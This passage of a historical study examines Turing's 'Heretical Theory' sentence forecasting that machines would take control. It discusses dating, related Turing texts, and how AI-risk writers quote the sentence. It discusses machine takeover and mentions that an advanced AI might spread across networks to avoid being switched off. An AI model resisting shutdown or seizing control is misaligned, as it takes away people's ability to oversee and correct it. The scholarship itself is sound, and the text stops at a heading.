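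Turing might have changed the text before delivering it. All four speakers departed from the original script before the January 1952 discussion went on air, and Turing changed the most. If the BBC broadcast the Heretical Theory, the surviving typescripts could likewise be drafts rather than a record of what he said. He certainly wrote the control sentence, assuming that the typists copied it faithfully, but proof of a broadcast would not show that he said it aloud in those words.

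The ideas in the text do not fix its date either. Copeland reads it as continuing the discussion of machine learning in the 1948 report and the *Mind* paper. Turing had discussed pleasure and pain signals more fully in 1948, and in a 1947 lecture he had already answered the objection from Gödel's theorem by pointing out that mathematicians make mistakes. The "indexes of experiences" appear nowhere else in his writings, so they cannot be matched to a dated text. Judging by content alone, he could have written the Heretical Theory at almost any time between 1948 and his death.

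### How closely the date can be fixed

The link with the Fifty-One Society narrows the possible dates considerably. If Copeland is right that the programme first went on air in 1951, Turing could only have given the talk on it between the start of that year and his death in June 1954, a period of a little under three and a half years. He could have written the paper earlier.

If the talk was a broadcast, the range of possible dates is slightly narrower. Sara Turing and Proudfoot both treat the May 1951 talk as Turing's first broadcast, so an appearance on *The Fifty-One Society* would have come after 15 May 1951. An author who says that Turing forecast machine control on the radio early in 1951 contradicts both of them.

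Other evidence favours the earlier part of the range. Copeland writes that Turing's research on how living things take shape dominated his final years. Turing still published on computer chess in 1953, so he had not given up machine intelligence, but his national radio broadcasts on it were in 1951 and January 1952. In March 1952 a court convicted him of homosexual acts, which were then a crime. The BBC may have been less willing to invite him after that, though there is no direct evidence that it was.

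A BBC producer's impression of Turing also makes a date much before 1951 less likely. Archibald Clow met Turing in Manchester in 1950 while looking for new speakers, and reported that he seemed reluctant to talk along the lines of his *Mind* paper. Clow suspected that a poor reaction to the paper had made him "excessively cautious". If Turing was that wary of his own published argument, he probably would not have offered an audience a "heretical theory" in the same months. But this is only one man's impression, and Turing may have been less cautious with friends than with a BBC producer.

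The best guess for a broadcast is therefore the second half of 1951 or the first weeks of 1952. The archivists' "c. 1951" fits this estimate fairly well, but a plain "1951" is more precise than the evidence allows. Nobody has yet produced a document that establishes the exact day or month.

Calling the text a lecture or talk is safer than calling it a broadcast. The archivists and Copeland agree that Turing presented it to the Fifty-One Society, although Copeland may have relied on the archivists. Calling it a BBC broadcast also assumes that the Society was the radio programme and that Turing's edition went on air. This is more likely than not, because the name matches, the text is a suitable length and Copeland changed his description after speaking to a member of the panel. The statement that Turing made the forecast "on the BBC in 1951" is less certain than either the broadcast or the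 year, because it needs both to be right.

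## What Turing's other texts say about machines overtaking people

Turing spoke on the BBC in May 1951 about machines that might be more intelligent than people, and nobody doubts the date. That talk is a different text from the Heretical Theory and does not contain the control sentence. The 1948 report, the *Mind* paper and the January 1952 discussion also have passages about machines rivalling or defying people, but Turing does not forecast in any of them, or in the May 1951 talk, that machines will take control.

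### The 1948 report

Turing wrote the 1948 report after a year's leave from the National Physical Laboratory. He had asked in mid-1947 to spend a year in Cambridge, when work on the computer he had designed at the laboratory was going badly. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin (a grandson of the naturalist), explained in a letter that Turing wanted to see how much of the work of the "higher" parts of the brain a machine could do, and whether it could learn by experience.

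Turing wrote the report for his superiors. According to Copeland, Turing worried that they would find it "a bit thin for a year's time off", and Darwin dismissed it as a "schoolboy's essay" unsuitable for publication. Two members of the laboratory's staff printed it in 1968 in a collection called *Key Papers: Cybernetics*, and *Machine Intelligence 5* included another edition in 1969. Sara Turing had printed the Heretical Theory in 1959, so for most of the 1960s that paper was the only text by Turing in print with a title beginning "Intelligent Machinery".

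The titles of the report and the Heretical Theory both begin with "Intelligent Machinery", so the two texts are easy to confuse, especially when both titles are shortened to those words. Turing's typed draft of the report has only those two words as its title, and the finished version adds "A Report by A. M. Turing".

Turing begins the report by asking why people usually assume that machinery cannot behave intelligently. He lists five reasons:

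- People are unwilling to admit that humanity could have rivals in intellectual power.
- Some people believe that trying to build such machines is irreverent, like Prometheus stealing fire from the gods.
- Until about 1940, machinery could do only very straightforward and often repetitive jobs.
- Gödel's theorem and related results seem to set limits on machines that do not apply to people.
- Any intelligence in a machine seems to be only a reflection of its maker's.

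In the report, Turing comes closest to the control sentence when he discusses people's unwillingness to admit that they could have a rival. He says that intellectuals feel it as much as other people do, because they "have more to lose", and that everyone who admits the possibility agrees that it would be very disagreeable. He compares this with another animal species superseding us, which he says would be almost as disagreeable and is indisputably possible in theory.

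Turing is explaining a prejudice here, not making a forecast. He calls the objection "purely emotional" and thinks argument would do little to overcome it, though building the machines might. But he concedes that it is bound to leave people "rather uneasy about the whole project", at least for the time being.

The report also mentions a physical danger. Turing considers building a complete artificial man, with television cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. To learn things for itself, this robot would have to roam the countryside, where it would seriously endanger ordinary citizens. He presumably means by accident, since he expects the robot to be immense and never suggests that it would want to hurt anyone. He rejects the plan as too slow and impracticable, and proposes a "brain" with almost no body instead. The machine in the Heretical Theory is of this second kind. It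 has no hands or feet, so it could not hurt people by blundering into them.

In the report, Turing divides machinery into "controlling" machinery, such as a telephone, which only deals with information, and "active" machinery, such as a bulldozer, which is meant to have a physical effect. This distinction is unrelated to power over people, so searching the report for the word "control" would be misleading.

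Turing also discusses how to give a machine initiative. He imagines letting a computer make more and more of its own choices, until its behaviour follows from a small number of general principles. Once those principles were general enough, people would no longer need to intervene, and the machine would have "grown up". Turing presents this independence as a goal of the research and does not ask whether a grown-up machine might become a threat. He never forecasts in the report that machines will surpass people, and he does not mention Butler.

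### The *Mind* paper

Turing wrote the *Mind* paper for a wider academic audience. Gandy later described it as "propaganda" more than a deep contribution to philosophy. He thought Turing wanted philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. Gandy also remembered Turing reading parts of it aloud, always with a smile and sometimes with a giggle, so Turing may not have meant every remark in it literally.

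In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing answers nine objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he calls the "Heads in the Sand" objection, is that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. He says that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who think about the question at all. In his view, people like to believe that they are superior to the rest of creation, and if they were necessarily superior, they would be in no danger of losing their "commanding position".

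That phrase is the closest in the paper to the control sentence, because someone who loses a commanding position may lose it to someone else. But Turing is describing other people's fear. He does not say that the fear is correct, that machines would do the commanding, or how people would lose their position. He also says, in effect, that the objection is no argument against machine intelligence, because dreadful things can still happen.

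Turing answers with a joke. He thinks the objection too insubstantial to need refuting and suggests seeking consolation in the transmigration of souls instead. He may mean that people who are afraid of machines could hope to be reborn as machines. He does not explain the joke, but this reading would fit his argument just before it that an all-powerful God could give a soul to a machine.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing treats machines cleverer than people as a real possibility. In reply to the objection from Gödel's theorem, he says that a person who catches one machine in a mistake has triumphed over that machine only. There might be people cleverer than any given machine, but there might then be other machines cleverer still, and so on. He raises this possibility to answer the claim that human minds are superior in principle, and he does not say whether people or machines would end up cleverer.

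In the *Mind* paper, Turing also compares minds to atomic piles (early nuclear reactors). A neutron entering a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He suggests that most human minds are like the smaller pile, because an idea put to them produces less than one idea in reply on average. A few are "super-critical" and can turn one idea into a whole theory. He asks whether a machine could be super-critical too. This resembles the step in the Heretical Theory where machine thinking, once started, soon outstrips ours, but here Turing describes growth in the number of ideas that follow from one idea, and he draws no conclusion about people falling behind.

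On the last page he hopes that machines will eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He welcomes the rivalry that people who raise the "Heads in the Sand" objection dread. The word "compete" does not imply that machines would win, and he turns at once to whether to start with chess or with teaching a machine to understand and speak English.

Like the Heretical Theory, and unlike the other three texts, the *Mind* paper refers to Butler's *Erewhon*. But Turing only lists the novel's machine chapters in the bibliography and never mentions Butler in the body of the paper, so readers have to guess why. The book most obviously fits the "Heads in the Sand" objection, because the Erewhonians feared their machines enough to destroy them. The entry shows that Turing connected Butler with thinking machines by October 1950, but not that he had already concluded that machines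 would take control.

### The May 1951 talk

*Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) examines the series that included the May 1951 talk. The BBC invited five British computing pioneers to speak about their work to educated non-specialists. Each talk lasted about 20 minutes. By a 1949 estimate, a Third Programme broadcast had an audience of around 90,000, which was small for the BBC but included many academics, artists and other intellectuals.

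The producer, T. S. Gregory, was a former Methodist minister who had become a Roman Catholic and was mainly interested in philosophy and theology. Maurice Wilkes, another of the speakers, told Jones that Gregory had not briefed him. If Gregory did not brief Turing either, Turing himself chose to bring up the dangers of intelligent machines.

The BBC recorded the talks on discs before broadcasting them, and its staff typed transcripts from the recordings. The discs are gone, but the transcripts survive, so for the May talk scholars have both Turing's corrected script and a record of what he actually said. Nobody has found anything comparable for the Heretical Theory.

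Most of the talk defends the view that it is not altogether unreasonable to call digital computers brains. Ten days earlier, Hartree had told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing agreed that people used computers in this way, but thought they could be used differently. A digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine, so if a brain is a machine of that sort, a large enough computer with the right program could imitate a brain. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to write the program.

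Near the end, Turing turns from what he calls the rational arguments to the "irrational" ones. Many people, he says, strongly oppose the idea of a thinking machine simply because they do not like it. He then explains what there is to dislike:

1. A thinking machine might turn out to be cleverer than people, "and then where should we be?"
2. Perhaps people could stay in charge of such machines, say by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, we would feel greatly humbled as a species.
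3. The pig or the rat might also supersede us, which would be a similar danger and humiliation. Hardly anyone disputes that this is possible in theory.
4. We no longer worry about pigs and rats, because we have lived with them for so long without their becoming much more intelligent. We feel that if they ever overtake us, it will not be for several million years.
5. The danger from machines is much closer. If it comes at all, it will almost certainly come "within the next millennium".
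6. That is remote but "not astronomically remote", and it is certainly something that can give us anxiety.

The second step is the closest Turing comes to the question of control in any of the four texts. "Even if we could" leaves open that we could not, and people would need to switch off the power at strategic moments only if the machines might otherwise do something people did not want, though Turing does not say what. His point is that we would feel humiliated by superior machines even if we stayed in charge.

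Turing had already used the third step's comparison of machines with a rival animal species in the 1948 report, but only to explain why people disliked the idea. In the talk he also uses it to say how soon the danger might come. Pigs and rats would have to become more intelligent by evolution, whereas people are deliberately trying to build thinking machines.

Turing's "within the next millennium" applies only if the danger "comes at all", so the sentence does not show how likely he thought the danger was. He could have believed there was only a one in five chance that machines would ever overtake people, and still have been almost certain that, if they did, it would happen within a thousand years. He would then have put the chance of its happening in that period at just under one in five. "This new danger" could mean machines that are more intelligent than people, machines that supersede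 people, or both, but Turing does not describe it as machines taking control.

Turing calls these arguments irrational, but he doesn't say that the fear itself is foolish, and he accepts that the danger can give us anxiety. These statements are consistent if "irrational" refers to using the fear as evidence that machines cannot think. The prospect of thinking machines may be unpleasant enough to justify worry if they are possible, but its unpleasantness is no reason to believe that they are impossible.

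Turing says that speakers on this subject usually offer "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate. He offers none because he believes machines have no such limit. He hopes that nobody will put much effort into giving machines a human shape, which he compares to making artificial flowers. He ends the talk more hopefully, saying he believes that trying to make a thinking machine will help us find out how we think ourselves.

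At least one listener noticed the passage about danger. Jones quotes Martin Armstrong's review in *The Listener* of 24 May 1951, in which Armstrong says that people who dislike the idea ask "where would we be?" Armstrong disliked it too, but because he thought it a misuse of words, not because it frightened him. He wrote "would" where Turing's script has "should", so a British reviewer of the time evidently heard no recommendation in Turing's "should". This supports reading "we should have to expect" in the control sentence as a prediction.

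Another listener, Christopher Strachey, then a schoolteacher and later a leading theorist of programming, wrote Turing a four-page letter. He found the talk "most stimulating" and suspected that many people would find it provocative. But he spent most of the rest of the letter on a different part of the talk, Turing's suggestion that programming a machine to think would be like teaching. Turing missed the first broadcast but, according to his mother, plucked up the courage to listen to the repeat in July.

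### How the May 1951 talk differs from the Heretical Theory

Of the four texts, the May 1951 talk is the easiest to confuse with the Heretical Theory. The two differ considerably in their details, but both date from around 1951 and have a link with the BBC, and Turing considers machines that surpass people at or near the end of each text.

| Point | The Heretical Theory | The May 1951 talk |
|---|---|---|
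| Date | Estimated as "c. 1951" | 15 May 1951, repeated 3 July |
| Link with the BBC | Probably broadcast on *The Fifty-One Society*, but no record found | Certainly broadcast on the Third Programme |
| How likely machines are to surpass us | "Seems probable", once machine thinking has started | They "might" think more intelligently |
| Why they would | They do not die, and they sharpen their wits by conversing | No reason given |
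| Who would be in charge | We should have to expect the machines to take control | People might keep the machines subservient |
| When | "At some stage" | Almost certainly within a millennium, if at all |
| Comparison | Butler's *Erewhon* | The pig and the rat |
| Human reaction | Opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs | Humiliation and anxiety |
| Final thought | Machines taking control | Learning how we think ourselves |

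The most important difference is whether people would stay in charge. In the talk, Turing accepts that they might, by controlling the power supply, but in the Heretical Theory he mentions no such safeguard and expects them to lose control. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since people might keep machines subservient for a while and lose control later.

Butler's treatise argues that people can no longer survive without machines, which answers the idea of switching off the power. People that dependent could still turn their machines off, but they would not survive doing so. If Turing had this argument in mind when he referred to *Erewhon*, it would explain how machines without hands could take control from people who can reach the switch. However, he never connects the two ideas, and he mentions the switch only in the talk and Butler only in the Heretical Theory.

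The dates of the two texts are too uncertain to show whether Turing went from thinking that people might keep machines subservient to expecting machines to take over. That change would require the Heretical Theory to be the later text. It probably is if Turing first delivered it on the radio, because the May talk seems to have been his first broadcast. But he could have written it earlier, and he might have softened his view in the May talk for a national audience.

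Because of these differences, readers also cannot safely use one text to fill gaps in the other. Combining the talk's "within the next millennium" with the control sentence would produce a forecast that Turing does not make in either text, that machines will take control within a thousand years. Similarly, he describes the anxiety in the talk as a response to machines cleverer than us, and he does not say in the Heretical Theory how he feels about machines taking control.

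### The January 1952 discussion

Gregory also produced the January 1952 discussion. A BBC listing for the first broadcast, on 14 January, describes Turing only as a lecturer in mathematics at Manchester. In his introduction, Braithwaite said the purpose was to discuss whether calculating machines could be said to think "in any proper sense of the word".

Copeland's edition follows a BBC script, which has a note that nobody in the Talks Department had checked it against the broadcast. The speakers may therefore have used different words on air, although the general course of the discussion was probably the same.

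In the discussion, Turing describes a test in which a jury questions a hidden machine, or sometimes a hidden man, and reads typed answers. The machine passes if it convinces a considerable proportion of the jury that it is human. Newman suggests that it will be a long time before a machine stands any chance "with no questions barred", and Turing agrees: "at least 100 years, I should say." Readers could mistake this forecast about the test for a date when machines would overtake people.

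The 1952 forecast is much more cautious than Turing's earlier ones. In the *Mind* paper he expected that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. As Copeland notes, the 1952 forecast seems to concern a more substantial success, so the two are compatible. The May 1951 talk is harder to reconcile with the 1952 forecast. Turing thought it probable in that talk that by the end of the century it would be "extremely difficult" to tell a machine's answers from a man's, and he mentioned no time limit on the questioning. Either he had become more cautious in the eight months after the talk or he had a harder test in mind in 1952.

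All three forecasts are about machines imitating people, not surpassing them. A machine could pass for an ordinary person without being cleverer than anyone. It could also be far better than people at many kinds of thinking and still fail the test because its answers did not sound human. In the *Mind* paper, Turing raises the possibility of machines doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. "At least 100 years" therefore can't be used to date the "stage" he mentions in the control sentence.

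None of the four speakers suggests in the script that machines will take control. The closest they come is a discussion of disobedience. Jefferson doubts that a machine could reject a program because it disliked it, as people reject new ideas. Newman replies that he could easily make a machine print words to that effect, but that this would be a childish trick. Turing does not plan to teach machines to throw "temperamental scenes", but thinks that something similar is likely to occur as a by-product of genuine teaching. He assumes that the teacher stays in charge, and expects people to be more interested in curbing such behaviour than in encouraging it.

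Braithwaite's argument about learning matters more for the control sentence. He argues that a machine could not learn from experience in general, as people do, without something like appetites. People attend to what interests them, and their interests come from their desires and instincts. A machine without such "springs of action" could learn only the particular tasks that people gave it. If he is right, anyone who wanted a machine that could learn generally would have to give it something like wants of its own.

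In the Heretical Theory, Turing does not explain why clever machines would want to take control. Braithwaite's argument could supply part of the explanation, though a machine could want something without wanting power over people. Braithwaite does not pursue this, and when Newman later reminds him of the appetites, he says that the problems they would raise "are not properly our concern today".

Turing also hopes for a "snowball effect" in which everything a machine learns makes it easier to learn more, partly because it is learning how to learn. This could explain why he thought machine thinking would soon outstrip ours once it started. In the discussion, however, he presents the effect only as something successful teaching would require. In his own experiments, the machine had learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of help.

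In the Heretical Theory, Turing says that machines would sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. In the programme, this idea comes up only as a joke at his expense, when Jefferson closes by saying that it would be fun one day to hear two machines on the radio discussing why human beings think that they think.

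## How Turing scholars read the sentence

Jefferson's remark about two machines talking on the radio was a joke. Scholars disagree about how much Turing was joking too when he wrote that machines would take control.

Some of the disagreement comes from running together three different things he might have been doing:

- **Predicting:** saying what he believed would happen, or would happen under certain conditions.
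- **Joking:** either putting a sincere belief in a funny way, or being ironic and not meaning what he said.
- **Warning:** presenting the outcome as bad, usually to give people a reason to act.

One sentence can do more than one of these things. Only irony would mean that Turing wasn't predicting that machines would take control, so showing that he was being funny is not enough to show that he didn't expect it.

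### Copeland's "comic-strip stuff"

In his introduction to Turing's text, Copeland calls its closing vision of the future "now hackneyed" and adds, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." But he thinks the images reveal Turing's "profound grasp" of what the universal machine could become, when the only computers were tiny and nobody had programmed them to do more than the simplest tasks.

Copeland probably calls the ending "comic-strip stuff" because it resembles pulp science fiction, not because he thinks Turing was trying to be funny. His praise makes sense only if Turing was at least partly serious, since saying that machines could outstrip people would hardly show insight if Turing didn't believe it. Copeland doesn't argue against any step in Turing's reasoning.

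The idea of machines taking control was already familiar in Turing's day. According to *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a post on Oxford University Press's blog, newspapers of the late 1940s and early 1950s told readers that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Turing's "take control" is close to this language, so he may have been borrowing a newspaper cliché, but he also gave reasons for it, such as that machines would not die.

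### Was Turing mocking the fear of machines?

In *Mocking AI Panic*, Proudfoot (2015) describes Turing's response to public alarm as "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge". She thinks Turing followed Butler in making fun of the fear that machines would get out of control. She finds the serious edge in his remark that we should feel greatly humbled as a species, a lesson he seemed to her almost to welcome.

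Her evidence for the mockery comes mainly from the May 1951 talk, which she quotes together with the sentence about machines taking control. Turing's comparison with pigs and rats is funny and on its own would make the fear of machines look silly, but he would have had no reason to add that the danger from machines is "much closer" if he only wanted to ridicule the fear.

The mockery is even harder to find in the Heretical Theory, because nobody in the passage is afraid of machines taking control. Turing mentions opponents who lack religious toleration and intellectuals who fear for their jobs. He brings up control at the end, as his own conclusion.

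An Oxford University Press post makes a stronger claim than Proudfoot. It describes Turing as satirising both the hopes and the fears of his time, and counts as satire his remark that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing. It also claims that he signalled his irony by citing Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. But it applies this claim to the line about the pig and the rat, which comes from the May talk, where Turing never mentions Butler. The argument would better fit the sentence about machines taking control, which the post does not quote.

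The post is also inconsistent about when to take Turing at his word. It treats the pig and the rat as irony, but a few paragraphs later it relies on his description of the danger as "remote", which comes from the same passage. It leaves out the rest of his phrase, "but not astronomically remote". A reader who takes one remark as a joke and the other as a serious forecast needs a reason for treating them differently.

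Turing did joke about machines. In June 1949 he told *The Times* that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. A *British Medical Journal* editorial commented that he probably did not mean this to be taken too seriously. But he also told the newspaper that machines could enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He evidently meant this, because he repeated much the same hope, without a joke, in the *Mind* paper the next year.

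The mathematician Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, writes in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test* (2008) of Turing's "iconoclastic humour" and says that Turing always enjoyed the apparent contradiction in the phrase "intelligent machinery". But Hodges also treats machine intelligence as a serious research programme that occupied Turing for years. Turing's humour is therefore weak evidence that he was being ironic in any particular sentence.

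### What citing *Erewhon* shows

Turing's reference to a satirical novel, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, is the best evidence in the passage for an ironic reading. He could have left it out if he had wanted listeners to take the forecast solemnly.

How much Turing's reference to Butler shows about his own attitude depends on what Butler was satirising. Proudfoot writes that Butler was, "of course", ridiculing opponents of the machine age. If so, the reference would suggest that Turing sided with Butler against them. But Butler said in his preface that his target was another book's misuse of analogy, so "of course" is too strong. Turing could also have borrowed Butler's idea without sharing his attitude.

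Turing seems to have valued the idea. His mother recalled that he especially liked *Erewhon* and thought it might have led him to consider building an intelligent machine. In the bibliography of the *Mind* paper, Turing lists the novel's machine chapters alongside works on mathematical logic by Kurt Gödel and Alonzo Church. He may have enjoyed the incongruity, but he was also treating the novel as a source.

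One of Turing's critics had already brought *Erewhon* into the debate. A few days after the sonnet remark appeared, *The Times* printed a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, who urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He suggested that even materialists would have to guard against the possible hostility of the machines, as Butler's Erewhonians had done. If Turing had this letter in mind when he referred to the novel, he might have been cheerfully conceding that Trethowan was right about where the machines would lead. That would be a joke at Trethowan's expense, but it would not withdraw the prediction. There is no direct evidence that Turing was responding to the letter, although he would probably have noticed one about himself in a national newspaper.

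Anyone who reads the sentence as ironic also has to explain what Turing really meant. If he meant that machines would *not* take control, he gave no reason for thinking so, and every step just before the control sentence supports the opposite conclusion.

### Satire on intellectuals

Another reading is that Turing was satirising intellectuals who guard their own power, while really expecting machines to surpass them. On this reading, he hoped that machines would turn these intellectuals into ordinary people and help to spread power more evenly. The satire would then depend on the prediction, because the intellectuals look foolish only if machines really will surpass them.

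Turing's other texts support this reading well. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, he said that the "masters" who planned a computer's work might refuse to let it take over their jobs, and might surround their work with mystery and make excuses in "well chosen gibberish". In the *Mind* paper, he suggested that intellectual people were especially inclined to believe in human superiority because they valued the power of thinking more highly than others did.

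It also explains the joke about jobs in the Heretical Theory. The work of keeping up with the machines is a poor consolation, since Turing adds at once that the intellectuals would probably fail. His forecast that machines would soon outstrip us begins with the word "for", which makes it the reason there would be so much to do. The joke depends on that forecast, because without it the intellectuals would have nothing to keep up with.

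But the reading fits the end of the passage less well. After the joke, Turing stops talking about intellectuals. He says the machines would outstrip "our feeble powers" and that "we" should have to expect them to take control, which includes himself and everybody else. He also says that control would pass to the machines, which is not the same as spreading power among ordinary people. He may have hoped for a more equal society, but he doesn't express that hope here.

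### The case for a sincere prediction

The phrase "for the sake of argument" counts little against a literal reading, because Turing largely believed the assumption it introduces, even though people often use the phrase for assumptions they do not believe. Earlier in the text, he states as his own "contention" that machines can be constructed which will imitate the behaviour of the human mind very closely, and he spends most of the paper defending this. He asks his audience to assume that the machines are possible because they may still doubt it, and because he wants to move on to the consequences.

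Turing worded the sentence about machines taking control as a conclusion. "Therefore" ties it to the reasons before it, and "have to" presents the expectation as unavoidable given those reasons. The argument starts from Turing's own view that thinking machines are possible. People also use such wording in mock arguments, where an absurd conclusion discredits the starting point, but if Turing had thought this conclusion absurd, he would have been giving his opponents a reason to reject his own view.

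Turing could also easily have withdrawn the prediction, but he ended the text with the sentence about machines taking control and did not soften it or turn it into a joke.

The word "heretical" in the title also suggests that Turing believed what he said, since heretics normally believe their heresies. According to The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, a page on Hodges's website, Turing "happily called himself 'a heretic'" for putting forward an unpopular view. His mention of Galileo fits this reading too, since Galileo's opponents persecuted him for a theory that turned out to be right.

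Hodges does not interpret the control sentence on that page, where he mentions the Heretical Theory only as "another 1951 lecture". But he discusses the idea in the *Mind* paper that machine intelligence could take off once it reached a critical mass. He says this idea logically implies that machines would surpass human abilities as well as match them. This supports the step in which machines outstrip us, but not the further step in which they take control.

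Hodges also suggests that Turing's "dogmatism about machine intelligence" peaked in 1950. In the May 1951 talk, Turing allowed that quantum mechanics might make the brain's behaviour impossible to calculate, in which case a computer might be unable to imitate it. In his last published paper, in 1954, he wrote that Gödel's theorem showed a need for "common sense", and did not claim that a machine could supply it. The Heretical Theory contains neither doubt. That would fit Hodges's account better if Turing wrote it around 1950 than if he wrote it later, but its date is too uncertain to test the idea.

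On the literal reading, Turing therefore made a conditional prediction, but he did not say how sure he was of the whole chain of reasoning.

### Why it is not quite a warning

The control sentence is not a warning, because Turing does not call the outcome bad, advise anyone to prevent it or suggest that people should stop building machines. The only disparaging word nearby is "feeble", which he applies to humans.

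The May 1951 talk comes closer to a warning, because Turing accepts in it that the prospect can give us anxiety. This is good evidence that he did not regard the whole subject as comic. But he recommends no precautions there either, apart from mentioning the power switch.

The treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* warns the Erewhonians to destroy their machines before it is too late. Turing refers to the book for how machines would take control and doesn't mention this remedy. A reader could argue that he took over the warning along with the story, but his words don't show that he did. Readers who think machine control would be terrible can reasonably treat his prediction as a reason to act, but they are adding that judgement themselves.

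### Whether the setting changes the meaning

If Turing read the text to the BBC's Fifty-One Society, he was probably speaking to a panel of intellectuals. One regular member, Polanyi, had encouraged him to publish his views on machine intelligence. The joke about intellectuals losing their jobs would then have been at its members' expense. A startling last line would have given the panel something to argue about, so Turing might have stated his conclusion more boldly than he would have in a journal.

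Listeners at home who did not know Turing or his friends could easily have missed the teasing and heard only the forecast, whereas almost everyone in a private club might have understood the joke. Even on the highbrow Third Programme, about a third of the audience was working class, according to a BBC report cited in IEEE Spectrum, and the Home Service presumably reached a still broader public.

The setting can therefore help in judging how much Turing may have exaggerated and whom he was teasing, but it gives no reason to think he meant the opposite of what he said. His tone of voice might have given such a reason, but no recording of him survives.

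### What a shortened quotation loses

Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* quotes Turing's sentence only as far as "take control". Just before the quotation, Turing's nephew argues that people need to be ready and that pulling the plug on an advanced AI would not work, because it could spread across computer networks. Placed after this argument, Turing's sentence reads as an early version of the same warning.

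Quoted without the lines before it, the sentence no longer reads as conditional. Readers cannot see that Turing was assuming the machines to be possible, or that he called it only "probable" that they would overtake us. "Therefore" has nothing to refer to, so the conclusion sounds like a prophecy and readers cannot check the reasoning. They also miss the joke about the intellectuals, which is the main sign that Turing was enjoying himself.

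Cutting the reference to Butler removes the only explanation Turing offers of how machines would take control. Without it, readers won't know to look up *Erewhon*, where people slowly become dependent on their machines, and may instead imagine a sudden revolt by hostile computers, which Turing never describes. They also lose the evidence for irony, so they can't judge whether the scholars who hear mockery in the passage are right.

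Information Age follows the sentence with a version of the last line of the *Mind* paper, that we can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty that needs to be done. In the *Mind* paper, the work that needed to be done was building thinking machines, but next to a forecast of machine control, the line sounds like a call for precautions.

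## How AI risk books date, place and word the sentence

Of twelve texts that quote or paraphrase Turing's sentence, eight date it. Seven give 1951, and the other, a magazine article, wrongly attributes it to the 1950 *Mind* paper. Writers omit part of the sentence much more often than they misdate it. Eleven of the twelve texts quote it, but only one includes the clause about Butler.

*Human Compatible* (2019) is also the only book in the group. Its author, Stuart Russell, is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote a widely used AI textbook. He argues in the book that the usual way of building AI will fail once machines are cleverer than people, and proposes another.

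Four more of the twelve come from Russell's speeches and teaching. *What will happen if we succeed with artificial intelligence?* is a speech he gave at a government banquet in Oslo for the Kavli Prizes. The website ScienceNorway published it with an introduction that words Turing's sentence differently, so the introduction counts as a separate text. In *The Future of AI*, Russell and Song put the sentence on a slide for a Berkeley course. The University of Pittsburgh's *Stuart Russell, PhD* is the abstract of a lecture he was to give in Chicago.

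Three other writers use the sentence while discussing Russell. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) is by a reviewer who attended the first of Russell's Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) discusses Russell's ideas on a blog, and a columnist for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) comments on his lectures.

The remaining four have no obvious connection with him. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI risk for the discussion site LessWrong. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, publishes a page of quotations called *Quotes*. The other two are the articles by Proudfoot and Information Age.

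Eight other books are obvious places to look for the sentence:

- George Dyson's *Darwin among the Machines* (1997)
- Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005)
- James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013)
- Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014)
- Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017)
- Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020)
- Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020)
- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025)

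The comparison omits all eight, so it doesn't show whether those authors quote Turing's sentence or how they date it. It also omits books published in 2025 and 2026.

### The twelve texts compared

In the table, "main clause" means everything from "At some stage therefore" to "take control". "None" means the writer doesn't give that detail with the quotation.

| Work | Date given | Setting given | Words kept or dropped | Source cited |
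|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | 1951 | Lecture in Manchester, to the 51 Society | Whole sentence, including Butler | Typescript in the online Turing archive |
| Russell, Oslo speech | 1951 | None | "At some stage therefore" and Butler dropped | None |
| ScienceNorway's introduction to the speech | 1951 | None | Reworded: "We should expect that machines will take control" | None |
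| Russell and Song, slide | None | None | Main clause kept, Butler dropped | None |
| University of Pittsburgh, abstract | None | None | Paraphrase | None |
| Prospect | 1950, by implication | None | "At some stage" outside the quotation marks, "therefore" dropped, Butler mentioned separately | None |
| Wladawsky-Berger | 1951 | Answer to a question during a lecture | Main clause kept, Butler dropped | None |
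| APC | 1951 | None | "Therefore", "have to" and Butler dropped | None |
| Muehlhauser | 1951 | None | Main clause kept, Butler dropped | Numbered note |
| Proudfoot | None | None | "At some stage therefore" replaced by "And then", Butler dropped | None |
| Information Age | 1951 | A talk | Main clause kept with two added commas, Butler dropped | None |
| PauseAI | None | None | Main clause kept with one added comma, Butler dropped | None |

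Nine of the eleven quotations keep "have to"; ScienceNorway's introduction and the APC column omit it. Eight keep "at some stage", if Prospect's paraphrase counts, and six keep "therefore".

Seven of the eleven also quote Turing's earlier remark that machine thinking would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Six keep his "it seems probable". The Prospect reviewer starts the quotation after those words, so a claim Turing called probable reads as certain.

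None of the quotations begins early enough to show which printing of the text it came from.

### How many are right

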